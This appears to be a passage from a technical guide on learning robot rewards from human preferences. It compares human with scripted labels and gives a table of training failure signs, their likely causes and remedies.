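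PEBBLE's walker learned to use both legs from 200 human comparisons, which would cost $10 to $20 at 5 to 10 cents each. No number of scripted labels would have conveyed this human expectation, because the benchmark's reward gave the full score for walking on one leg.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) found that human and scripted answers often disagreed. In one example, a person judging a four-legged robot in a maze considered the direction it was moving, while the scripted teacher did not. The paper also found that some methods did better with scripted labels than with human ones on easy tasks such as walking. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), by contrast, one method did much worse with scripted labels. A scripted test can therefore make a method look better or worse than it would with people.

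Models cost less than people for thousands of routine comparisons. A few hundred human answers are still affordable, and they are most useful where a person is likely to notice something that the written task and the benchmark leave out.

### Failure signs and remedies

The signs below can appear at any stage, from the first comparisons to tests on a real robot. The causes listed are the most likely ones, so a designer should confirm them before changing the system.

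| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Raters often decline to choose, or change their answer when the order changes | Both trajectories are poor or nearly alike | Pair the robot's trajectory with a clearly different generated one, or drop the pair |
| Each rater is consistent, but they disagree with one another | They use different criteria | Ask about each criterion separately |
| The robot learns quickly, then becomes unstable | Generated trajectories are no longer better than the robot's own | Have a rater judge generated pairs, and stop using old ones |
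| The reward is nearly flat along a good trajectory | Poor credit assignment | Use shorter segments or copies edited at a few steps |
| The reward stays high after the robot undoes its work | Too few examples of late failure | Add trajectories that succeed and then fail |
| Accuracy is high, but a failed attempt gets a higher reward than a good one | Causal confusion | Ask about the failed behaviour, collect reasons and remove irrelevant inputs |
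| The policy fails, but a good attempt gets a higher reward | Policy training has not found the good behaviour | Train for longer or change the training settings |
| The reward changes with colour or background | The reward model relies on an irrelevant feature | Vary that feature in the training data |
| Smooth generated failures score higher than clumsy successes | The reward model has learned the generator's style | Add generated failures, and run generated actions in a simulator |
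| The benchmark score is high, but people dislike the behaviour | The reference reward leaves something out | Collect human comparisons of the finished behaviour |
| The policy works in simulation but fails on the real robot | The simulator differs from the real robot | Vary the simulated physics and sensors, and check the reward on real recordings |
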